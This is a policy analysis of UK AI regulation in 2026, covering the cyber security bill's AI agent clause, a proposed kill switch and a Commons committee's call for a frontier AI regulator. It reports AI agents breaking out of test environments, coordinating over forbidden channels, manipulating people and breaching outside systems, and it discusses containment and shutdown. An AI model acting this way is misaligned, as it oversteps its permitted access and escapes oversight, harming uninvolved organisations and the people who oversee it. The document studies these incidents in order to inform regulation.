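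Narayan's language changed after AI agents acted against real systems that summer. According to McCann's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* (2026), he said in August that stricter regulation was possible if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. In September the government refused to back a bill banning superintelligence, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). But on 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In the same letter he said he had not written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, though he had published a newspaper article on it.

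The government's stated position barely changed between January and September. On 28 September, Lord Wood of Anfield answered for the Foreign Office when Lord Goldsmith asked about talks with other governments on an international approach to regulating superintelligence. His answer, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), commits Britain to "a context-based regulatory approach" in which existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd had used practically the same sentence in January, before a change of prime minister and the abolition of the department she spoke for. Lord Wood described the sharing of research between governments but mentioned no talks about regulation.

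Two weeks later, at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan made his best-known promise, that "we will use every power at our disposal" and "we will legislate wherever necessary". According to the text, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he also said that the world is crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". In January Baroness Lloyd had told peers that it was still debated whether superintelligence was achievable, so this was a large change in how ministers described the problem.

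Lord Leong had made a similar pledge to the Lords eight months earlier, to legislate "where necessary", and neither minister said what would make a law necessary or who would decide. Narayan made his pledge in a speech at a university. Parliament can hold a minister to such a speech, but it is neither a bill nor a formal statement to the House.

Narayan's historical example supports a stronger policy than the one he announced. He recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He used this to argue, correctly, that a state needs expertise as well as law. But the inspectors had a Factory Act to enforce, and the AI Security Institute's experts have no equivalent Act.

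The AI minister seems to want better defence most of all. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he urged countries to prepare for attacks. A few days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that two pilot schemes had already used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems. Such work makes Britain harder to attack, whoever builds the model, but it does not affect which models companies build.

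### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

At Labour's conference in the autumn of 2026, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating, saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model based on the transformer, the design behind today's leading models (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

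The copyright argument starts from a real practical difficulty. Training a large language model involves copying enormous amounts of text, and British law generally requires permission to copy protected work. Getting permission from every owner would be slow and very expensive. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan meant this difficulty but was "overstating the position under English law".

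Buyers mainly objects that copyright law does not forbid training. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime. Copyright is mostly a private matter between the developer and the owners, and no official has the job of stopping a training run because the model might be dangerous.

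Copyright law would give photographers a case against a company that copied their photographs without permission to train a small picture generator. It would give nobody a case against a company that paid for every document it used and built a system that could defeat a country's defences. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to apply to the second company and not the first. Even unlicensed copying is not always an infringement, because British law has an exception for computer analysis in non-commercial research.

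British copyright law also has little reach over training abroad, so a company could avoid it by training its model in another country. Gregor Schmid, a partner at Taylor Wessing, pointed Breese to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the closest the British courts have come to testing the issue. Getty, a photograph agency, claimed that Stability AI had copied its pictures to train an image generator. By the time of the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and it dropped that claim.

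Narayan is more convincing about infrastructure, at least for now. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that British industrial electricity prices are three times American levels and that 80% of the country's operating data centre capacity is in London. Britain is not the cheapest place for a giant training run, but a company willing to pay those prices would need no permission to train a superintelligent system there.

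The government is also working to remove this obstacle. In her January reply Baroness Lloyd listed five "AI growth zones" to speed up the building of data centres, an expansion of national computing facilities, and more than £500 million for a unit backing British AI companies. In December 2024 ministers had also proposed relaxing the copyright rules so that developers could train on protected work unless its owner objected. These efforts make it hard to count the two obstacles as a safety policy.

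The most defensible version of Narayan's argument is that a domestic ban would achieve little at present, because nobody is about to build superintelligence in Britain. That may be right, but then Britain would also give up little by passing a ban, and the main reason to pass one would be its effect on other countries.

### Regulating use or regulating development

The point-of-use doctrine makes good sense for most AI. If a bank uses a model to help decide who gets a loan and a hospital uses the same model to help read scans, the mistakes to look for are different, and finding them takes different expertise. One set of rules for the model would probably be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Lord Tarassenko, who wanted a consultation on general-purpose systems, welcomed the government's approach for AI designed for a specific field.

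Lord Clement-Jones argued in the January debate that the approach "fails fundamentally" with superintelligence. If a system surpasses people in every domain, he said, they will already have lost the ability to control it, and rules about its use will come too late. His argument assumes that a much more intelligent system would necessarily escape control, which experts dispute. People who expect monitoring and safeguards to keep working have less reason to accept his argument.

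But a weaker form of the objection, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that a model can do harm before anyone uses it as a product. The OpenAI agents that compromised systems at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were in training and evaluation. No bank, hospital or employer had deployed them, so a sector regulator had no point of use at which to check them before they did harm.

The government's best reply to the criticism that ministers ignore AI development is that the AI Security Institute covers this earlier stage, and it is a fair one. Narayan told a parliamentary committee on 25 February 2026 that what the institute learns before deployment complements existing regulators' work, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). On this account, regulators supervise finished products with better information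 because the institute has already studied the models.

It leaves a gap in legal power, though. Unlike the institute, regulators can give orders, but mostly about products and services in their own sectors. None has clear power to stop the release of a general-purpose model that the institute thinks is dangerous.

The doctrine doesn't prevent the government from closing that gap. Ministers have always said that "most" AI, or the "vast majority" of it, should be regulated at the point of use, and they have not told Parliament what should happen to the rest. But the 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies at the frontier, which could coexist with point-of-use regulation for everyone else.

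On 26 January, Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, said that regulation of superintelligence would have to be global because companies can carry out AI research almost anywhere. This is a strong argument against relying on a British ban alone, but a much weaker one against imposing a safety duty on companies that sell frontier models in Britain.

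## The clause on AI agents in the UK's cyber security bill

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute acted on real computer systems in ways their operators had not intended. The government's main legislative response was to add a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill sets security duties for services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. The clause is the closest ministers have come to legislating on loss of control, but it does not fit the incidents well. The bill mostly regulates organisations that an agent might break into, while most of the agents belonged to companies that build AI.

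### What the agents did

The incidents followed a pattern that Narayan described in a written statement to Parliament on 7 September. Operators gave an agent a task, usually with some rules or details of its surroundings, and left it to work for hours or days, deciding for itself how to do the task. One agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels they were not meant to have. Some agents tried to get real people to take actions that the operators had not intended.

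Several of the organisations affected, such as Hugging Face, had no part in the tests. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber security tests, and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and nobody told the Australian government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is arguably the more worrying part, because for about three months Australian officials could not check whether the same thing had happened elsewhere or warn anyone who ran a similar system.

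### How ministers explained the incidents

Narayan told Parliament that all the incidents in the September statement occurred during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some test environments were misconfigured, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act as if they were after they reached the real internet. In the AI Security Institute's case, the testers had intentionally enabled internet access. Narayan concluded that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would have "almost certainly prevented these incidents". The statement does not mention the Medicare breach.

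This explanation is probably right about the immediate causes, because a correctly isolated test network is much harder to leave than a misconfigured one. But the operators were two of the world's leading AI developers and a government institute that works with the country's cyber security experts. If they did not follow good practice, some companies that deploy agents probably won't either.

Anthropic also criticised its models more harshly than the minister did. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. If that is right, better isolation would have contained the problem without removing it.

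More important for the bill, Narayan also wrote in the statement that the organisations affected had met their own countries' cyber security standards in every incident. The agents got in anyway, which is a reason to doubt that raising standards for potential victims will be enough.

The statement also cited £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two new programmes. One is on AI biosecurity, a separate problem from escaping agents, and the other is to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how the money would be divided. Five weeks later, on 12 October, Narayan told MPs that the government was still "taking the first steps" on the second programme (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ordinary emergency plans may not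 be enough because a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

### Advice from the National Cyber Security Centre

Until Parliament legislates, the main British guidance on running agents safely comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers. It published practical advice on deploying agents securely in August 2026 and is working on formal standards.

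The NCSC has also issued joint guidance with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. According to Osborne Clarke, the guidance says many of the risks involve familiar problems, such as controlling access, relying on suppliers and responding to incidents. Agents add new risks because they can act unpredictably or interpret instructions in unexpected ways, and their failures may be harder to notice or explain.

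This advice is voluntary, but some of it could acquire legal weight. Narayan said the government would consider whether to strengthen protections through a forthcoming statutory code of practice or through the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC tests that regulators use to judge how well organisations manage cyber risks. A hospital or energy company that ignored the advice might then have to justify itself to its regulator, though a software company outside the bill would not.

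### How agents came into the bill

The government introduced the bill in the Commons in November 2025, long before the incidents. It updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which Britain adopted while it was still an EU member. The central duties are to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. An organisation would have to send its regulator a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would also receive both. Organisations would have to report significant incidents that affected the security of a system even if the service was not interrupted.

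The Conservatives had raised the subject of autonomous systems in February. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), a transcript of the Commons committee's debate, records an amendment from Ben Spencer, the party's technology spokesman. It would have required incident reports to state whether a machine-learning system was materially involved in a kind of failure new to the sector. It included failures whose effects someone had prevented or reduced, so it would have captured some near misses.

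In October the government came round to a similar idea. Narayan said on the 12th that ministers were considering how the bill could help people understand and protect against loss of control, and gave near-miss reporting as an example. Aviation regulators have collected near-miss reports for decades because near misses are usually more common than disasters and have the same causes.

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, and the House of Lords agreed to it on 26 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and stopping them from happening again, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

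### The trigger and the powers

The clause applies when a compromise of security *may* be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. "May" is a sensibly low bar, because investigators can take weeks to establish what caused a breach. If the clause required proof, it would apply only after the most useful evidence had gone.

"Oversight or control" is also much broader than the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. An agent that nobody is watching could fall under the clause even if an engineer could switch it off in seconds. The broader wording is the better choice for an early-warning system, though it could produce many reports about trivial faults.

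The number of reports depends on terms that the clause leaves to secondary legislation. The regulations will have to distinguish agents from ordinary automated software, for example. Many businesses already use programs that call a language model at one step of a fixed routine, such as sorting incoming emails. A definition that included all of these programs would produce more reports than regulators could handle. Limiting it to systems that choose their own steps would target the problem better, but an organisation may not know whether its supplier has sold it such a system.

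The clause is backed by powers to inspect, test and fine. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads these as a "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models. The bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious breaches of its existing duties. Fines on that scale would matter even to the largest developers, if the clause applies to them.

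Smith's complaint about scrutiny is well founded. The government proposed the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and the Lords approved it a week after it was published. Two Lords committees, one on the constitution and one on delegated powers (powers to make secondary legislation), had reported on the bill in July, according to the list of papers in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The clause relies on delegated powers, but the reports came three months too early to cover it.

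Peers were already uneasy about how much the bill left to ministers. Lord Clement-Jones had questioned a power that would let a minister use regulations to change how Parliament scrutinises the bill's code of practice, according to a UK Parliament amendment paper. Consultation on the agent regulations will help, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

### Does the clause reach the companies that build the models?

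Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or a product built on an open-weight model, the developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier wherever it is based. The government's factsheet of 3 November describes a much narrower measure for services that the bill already regulates. The bill's text mostly supports the factsheet, with one exception.

The bill covers organisations based on the service they provide, whether or not they are foreign-owned. The 2018 regulations already apply to operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, and to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. The bill adds data centres above a certain size and *managed service providers*, the companies that run other organisations' IT. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that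 the newly added organisations are covered if they provide the relevant services in the UK, even if they are established elsewhere. Smith is right that the regime can reach foreign companies, but this was true before anyone proposed a clause on agents.

Building AI models is not on the list, so on an ordinary reading, training a frontier model does not bring a company under the bill. Some developers are covered for other reasons. Google, for instance, sells cloud computing, and a company that sells access to its model over the internet might count as a cloud service too. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, and Lord Clement-Jones follow the subject closely but evidently could not tell from the wording whether the definition of digital services includes language models and agents. They tabled an amendment to add "an AI product or service" to the definition. Parliament published it with a note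 that it *probes* this question, meaning that its purpose was to make a minister explain the text.

The exception is the power to designate critical suppliers, which does not exclude AI developers. A regulator can designate a supplier to an essential service if a cyber incident affecting that supplier could disrupt the service badly enough to have a significant impact on the economy or society.

However, the test covers only direct suppliers. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed extending it to suppliers that an essential service depends on "through one or more intermediaries". According to their explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, the change would let regulators address dependencies beyond "immediate contractual suppliers".

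Suppose a hospital trust buys an agent that schedules operations from a small British company, which built it on Anthropic's Claude. The British company is the direct supplier, so a regulator could designate it if a failure would be serious enough. The regulator could not designate Anthropic, which supplies the British company rather than the trust, but it could if the trust bought the agent directly from Anthropic. An open-weight developer is even further removed and may not know that the hospital exists, so it would be hard to call it the hospital's supplier. On this point, Smith's reading is broader than the bill's text.

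A regulator also has to designate each company individually, so a developer isn't covered automatically when a hospital signs up for its chatbot. The bill could therefore reach a handful of foreign developers through their largest contracts with essential services, but it doesn't give ministers a general power over AI companies worldwide. Its reach could grow if hospitals and power networks come to depend directly on two or three models, which is plausible. Its effect will also depend on the regulations, since ministers could use the powers to inspect and test more or less aggressively.

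Smith also worries that regulation will slow British access to the best models, which Britain needs for cyber defence and does not make itself. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The concern is reasonable, but the British figure is weak evidence against this clause. Britain has no frontier AI law, so something else must explain the 7%. A developer would have little reason to hold back a model because hospitals had to report incidents, though it might have more reason if it had to submit the model for testing.

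### Would it have caught the summer's incidents?

The clause would mostly not have applied. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents were in training or testing, neither of which is a regulated service. The AI Security Institute, a government body, is not in any of the regulated categories either. The clause would apply only if an agent compromised a regulated British organisation, or if such an organisation lost control of one of its own agents.

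A British version of the Medicare case would probably be covered, because health services are. But the duty to report starts only when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so if the NHS had not noticed the intrusion, the 24-hour reporting period would never have begun. If it had noticed, it might have been unable to tell an AI agent from a human hacker. The developer has logs that would show which it was, but on the narrow reading has no duty to tell anyone in Britain. This is the clause's most serious weakness, because late notification by a developer is what went wrong in Australia.

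The clause should be more useful over the next few years than it would have been in 2026, because hospitals, energy companies and IT contractors will run more agents of their own. When one of those agents goes wrong, the organisation responsible will be the one that has to report it. Regulators would then learn about failures that companies now have good reason to keep quiet about.

### The kill switch that ministers did not adopt

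Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed a different kind of measure, an emergency power drafted with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Under *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of the AI systems in it, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The amendment was for the bill's Commons report stage on 16 June, when all MPs could suggest changes. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Computer Weekly reported that it targeted a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

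The amendment also defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI believed this could have been the first legal definition of the term anywhere. The definition would have been awkward to use in an emergency, because a minister trying to shut down a system would not want to argue about whether it could upend international stability.

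The argument for the power is that the government should have the legal authority to act before an emergency begins. Without it, a data centre company might reasonably ask a minister for a legal basis before cutting off its customers, and an AI agent could do a great deal of harm during the delay. The power would also push data centres to work out how to shut down one system without shutting down the rest.

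A large data centre may host bank records and hospital systems alongside the dangerous model, so closing the whole building could do more damage than the agent. Sobel's option to shut down only the AI systems is much more practical, provided the operator knows which machines they are running on.

The other difficulty is that a British order can close only data centres in Britain, and most frontier models run largely in other countries. The power would not have helped in the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents unless the agents were running on British machines. It would be least effective against an agent that had already copied itself abroad.

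Peers returned to the idea in September, after the incidents. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported their call for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, and the objection that British organisations also need to rely less on foreign technology. The more a hospital depends on one foreign model, the more an emergency shutdown of that model would harm the hospital.

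Ministers accepted a duty to learn from incidents but declined a new power to stop one. However, the bill as introduced lets the Secretary of State direct a regulated organisation to act when a threat to its systems puts national security at risk. A minister could arguably use this power to make a regulated data centre disconnect an AI system, which weakens the claim that Britain would be powerless. But Parliament did not write it with runaway AI in mind, and a data centre might dispute whether it covers shutting down a customer's model. The government could have settled that doubt with a sentence or two in the October amendment. The Commons business committee has since asked for a broader power to stop dangerous AI, held by a new regulator.

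### The bill in December 2026

The bill is not yet law. MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and peers are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent. The agent clause will also require regulations, and the government has promised to consult industry on them, so organisations will not have to report a loss of control under it until some time after the bill becomes law.

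## The Commons committee's case for a frontier AI regulator

The agent clause leaves most companies that build frontier models outside the cyber security bill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to regulate these companies directly. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements and recommends ways to close them. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its recommendations carry political weight but are not binding.

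The committee bases its case on growth as well as danger. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth. The committee puts this at up to £38 billion of extra output a year, though the low end of the range would be about £12 billion. It argues that Britain will miss out on these gains if people do not trust AI. Ministers agree that trust matters. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain would capture the opportunity only "if people adopt it with trust". But people often use products they distrust, so safety is probably a better reason for a regulator than growth.

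### The evidence MPs heard

The committee took evidence on 13 October from former AI company researchers, then from the companies, then from officials. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. He left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture may have changed since.

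Both men are therefore better witnesses to a company's incentives than to the risks of its current models. Their account of those incentives still matters for the committee's argument, because a voluntary system depends on what companies choose to tell officials.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists senior policy staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as witnesses on the next panel. The committee had given them advance notice of its questions in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which asks whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing, and whether they would accept a duty to report deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing.

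The companies evidently gave different answers. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, described "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules, in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne wants regulation, so he had a reason to stress the disagreement, but some disagreement is to be expected. Strict rules on open weights, for example, could hurt a company that publishes its weights much more than one that keeps its models on its own servers. Byrne also said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

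### Knowing what developers are doing

Four of the ten gaps concern information: access to models, independent verification, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

Companies give officials access to test their models voluntarily today, and the committee wants to back that access with statutory powers. Verification is separate from access and involves an outsider checking what a company says about itself, such as a claim that it isolates its most capable systems from the internet. No British law requires this for frontier AI, so a company can largely choose who checks its claims and what they publish. According to Byrne's published transcript, Byrne told the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but the public can't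 judge them. A verifier with legal powers could read the full version and say whether the redactions were justified.

The agent clause's duties on incidents would fall mostly on the services that an agent breaks into, whereas the committee wants mandatory reporting to be part of the framework for frontier AI itself. Better reporting would also help ministers understand their own figures. The prime minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That could mean many more attacks, or that victims have become better at recognising and reporting them. A reporting duty with a fixed definition would make the trend easier to interpret after a year or two.

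British employment law already protects workers who disclose a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. An AI researcher worried about a lawful training run would have to rely on the health and safety ground, and no AI regulator exists to receive the disclosure. Creating legal duties for developers would help whistleblowers even if employment law stayed the same, because they could report breaches of those duties. But the protection generally covers only people who work in Britain, so it would help staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters much more than someone in Kokotajlo's position at OpenAI in California.

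### Deciding how much risk to accept

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The committee says such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers and industry. The committee is right in principle, since the people who would suffer from a disaster have no say in a company's internal risk policy.

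Deciding what the limit should be is much harder. British safety regulators have long treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as roughly the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from a large industrial plant. Engineers can estimate that risk for a nuclear power station partly because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often an advanced AI system would escape control, so a regulator would struggle to check whether a system met a limit written as a probability.

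A government could instead set limits on things that testers can measure. It might require a model's safeguards against biological misuse to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack. The AI Security Institute has found that this time varies from ten minutes to more than seven hours. Ministers would have to revise such limits often, because tests become too easy within months. The committee says regulation must become "more flexible", which probably means secondary legislation or rules made by the regulator. Parliament would then have less control over the system's most important numbers.

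Ministers also have a conflict of interest, since they are seeking investment from the companies whose risks they would judge. A requirement to publish the institute's advice alongside each limit would at least show when ministers had overruled it.

The other gap in this group is that British law doesn't require a developer to show that a general-purpose model is safe before launching it. When a parliamentarian asked in April 2026 about requiring independent assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan repeated the point-of-use doctrine, according to UK Parliament.

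It is not entirely clear how much evidence the committee wants. In its summary it complains of an absence of "safety-proof evidence", but the chapter has the milder heading "Pre-release safety evidence". Requiring proof would amount to a ban, while requiring developers to show test results against a published limit would be workable, if imperfect.

### Acting on a danger

The remaining four gaps are about what happens once somebody has found a problem.

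The committee wants controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release, including "enforceable containment". This is its clearest break with the government's doctrine of regulating AI at the point of use, and it would address the incidents of summer 2026 far better than the agent clause would. Existing criminal law is poorly suited to those incidents because the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised, and nobody at the companies directed the agents to break in. A containment rule would make the company responsible for containing the agent regardless of anyone's intent.

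The committee also wants a power to restrict or halt deployment. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, gave the Commons an example of why testing alone isn't enough. She said the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). Earlier in that exchange, a minister had told another MP that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. That power may help with images, but it would not let anyone halt a model's deployment on the grounds that it was too good at planning cyberattacks.

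The report covers open-weight models under the heading "irreversible release". Once a developer has published a model, a regulator could order British cloud companies to stop hosting it and tell hospitals and power companies not to use it, but could not delete the copies on private computers, which are the ones a criminal would use. Any effective safeguard therefore has to come before publication, such as a test of how easily someone could remove the model's protections. The committee notes that Chinese developers publish many of these models. Those developers may have little to lose by ignoring a British rule.

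Testing closed models would still be useful to a regulator. If the best open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cyber ability, a dangerous result from a closed model today gives hospitals and banks about half a year to prepare for an open-weight model with similar abilities, which nobody can switch off.

The last gap is in liability law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses are often smaller and know less about the risks. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers pay for injuries from defective products even without proof that they were careless, but it is unclear how far the Act covers software. Better liability law would help someone whose AI medical adviser gave dangerous advice, but it would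 do much less about a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

### Why not make the AI Security Institute the regulator?

The committee stresses that the institute "is not a regulator" and says its voluntary cooperation with companies must be "protected and strengthened". The natural way to meet both aims is to give these powers to a separate regulator and keep the institute as its technical adviser. A company could then discuss a weakness that is not yet fully understood with the institute's researchers without disclosing it directly to the regulator, which might fine it. Parliament would still have to decide which findings the institute must pass on, because companies would not be reassured if it shared everything and the regulator would lack information it needs if it shared nothing.

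Another reason to separate the regulator from the institute is that the institute could hardly investigate itself. In 2026, agents in one of its own tests acted against real people.

ControlAI has instead proposed turning the institute into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards on frontier models. This would be quicker and would keep scarce experts in one place. But the institute is currently in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, which is an awkward place for an independent regulator. On balance the separate body looks better, provided it can pay enough to hire people who understand what the institute tells it.

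The powers that the committee finds missing would let a regulator order a developer to open a model for testing, hand over safety evidence, fix its containment, or delay or withdraw a release. This would be a licensing system, whatever the law calls it, if a developer that had submitted its evidence had to wait for the regulator's permission to launch. If the developer could launch unless the regulator objected, it would be a disclosure duty with a power to stop releases.

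In its summary, the committee asks for evidence before release and for power to "restrict or halt deployment", but does not mention a licence. This is closer to a power to stop releases than a requirement to approve them. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore not hold up harmless updates, but a dangerous model could be released before the regulator had finished reviewing the evidence. This risk matters most for open weights, where a halt comes too late, so it would make sense to require permission for those releases alone.

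### The duty to prevent harm

The committee doubts that filling the gaps one by one will be enough, and says five "distinct but interlocking approaches" may be necessary. Targeted legislation would deal with known risks, and a general duty on developers to prevent harm would cover unknown ones. A framework of digital rights would give people protections and remedies. New offences would apply to people who misuse models, and an international convention would deal with what Britain can't control alone.

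The general duty is the most ambitious domestic proposal of the five. It would require developers to prevent harm and leave them to work out how, whereas a rule against a known danger requires a specific action, such as reporting an incident within a certain time.

British workplace safety law has worked this way since 1974. An employer must protect the public from risks created by its work "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing each risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it. A prosecutor has to show only that the public was exposed to a possible danger, not that anyone was hurt. On that basis, the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction of the Science Museum's trustees in 1993 over bacteria in the museum's cooling system. A similar duty on AI developers could apply to a badly isolated training run before any agent escaped.

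It would also reach further down the supply chain than the cyber security bill. If a small British company built a hospital's scheduling agent on Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic would owe the duty as the model's developer, even though it had no contract with the hospital.

How well the duty works would depend heavily on the standard Parliament chooses. An absolute duty to prevent all harm would be impossible to meet, since a model that can teach students chemistry can also explain some of it to someone planning a poisoning. A duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" is more realistic, but courts usually interpret that phrase by looking at what good companies already do, and frontier AI companies have largely invented their own good practice in the last few years. A regulator would therefore need to publish detailed guidance in the early years, which would make the duty more like the list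 of specific rules it was meant to supplement. The duty would still be worth having because it would cover a new danger as soon as someone discovered it, while a specific rule might take a year to write.

### Binding developers based abroad

The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the best models outside Britain's "jurisdictional reach". A British regulator would still have considerable power over Google DeepMind in London and any company with British staff, customers or bank accounts. It could require companies to provide access and evidence as a condition of selling a model in Britain, wherever they trained it.

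British rules are harder to enforce against companies with few ties to Britain. In 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act, and 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not refuse to pay, because both have offices and large customers in Britain. They could, however, launch their models later in Britain or not at all, which would leave British companies without tools that their competitors already had.

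The regulator's containment power would be the hardest to use abroad. An inspector can visit a laboratory in London but needs an invitation, or the help of the American authorities, to visit one in San Francisco. The regulator could demand containment records for any model on sale in Britain, but a company might never sell a model that it uses only internally to build its next one. Byrne and the prime minister were both worried about this use of AI, and domestic law can do very little about it abroad. That is a good argument for the committee's separate work on a global convention, but not for leaving the London laboratories unregulated in the meantime.

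### Lord Holmes's AI authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill on AI regulation in 2023. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks across the economy, according to *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026). It would also write principles such as safety, transparency and fairness into law, and address consent and payment for the material that goes into AI systems.

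Holmes's authority would mainly help existing regulators work together, for example when a job applicant doesn't know whether to complain about a biased program to the data protection regulator or the equality regulator. The committee is more concerned with a few developers whom no regulator supervises. Its proposed regulator could coexist with Holmes's authority. A merged body would risk spending most of its time on everyday complaints, which would be far more numerous.

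Holmes cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. Such polls measure the idea's popularity, but not how people would feel if a regulator delayed a product they wanted. In a Lords debate that Holmes secured on 4 June 2026, Lord Harper, a fellow Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament (2026)). That works for AI in banking or medicine, which have regulators, but no existing regulator covers a model still in training. In the same debate, another peer pointed out that the government was already legislating across sectors on cyber security but had hesitated to do so on AI safety (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

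### The government's response so far

The government normally replies to select committee reports within two months, so its reply to this one is due by 18 January 2027. It had not replied by 5 December 2026.

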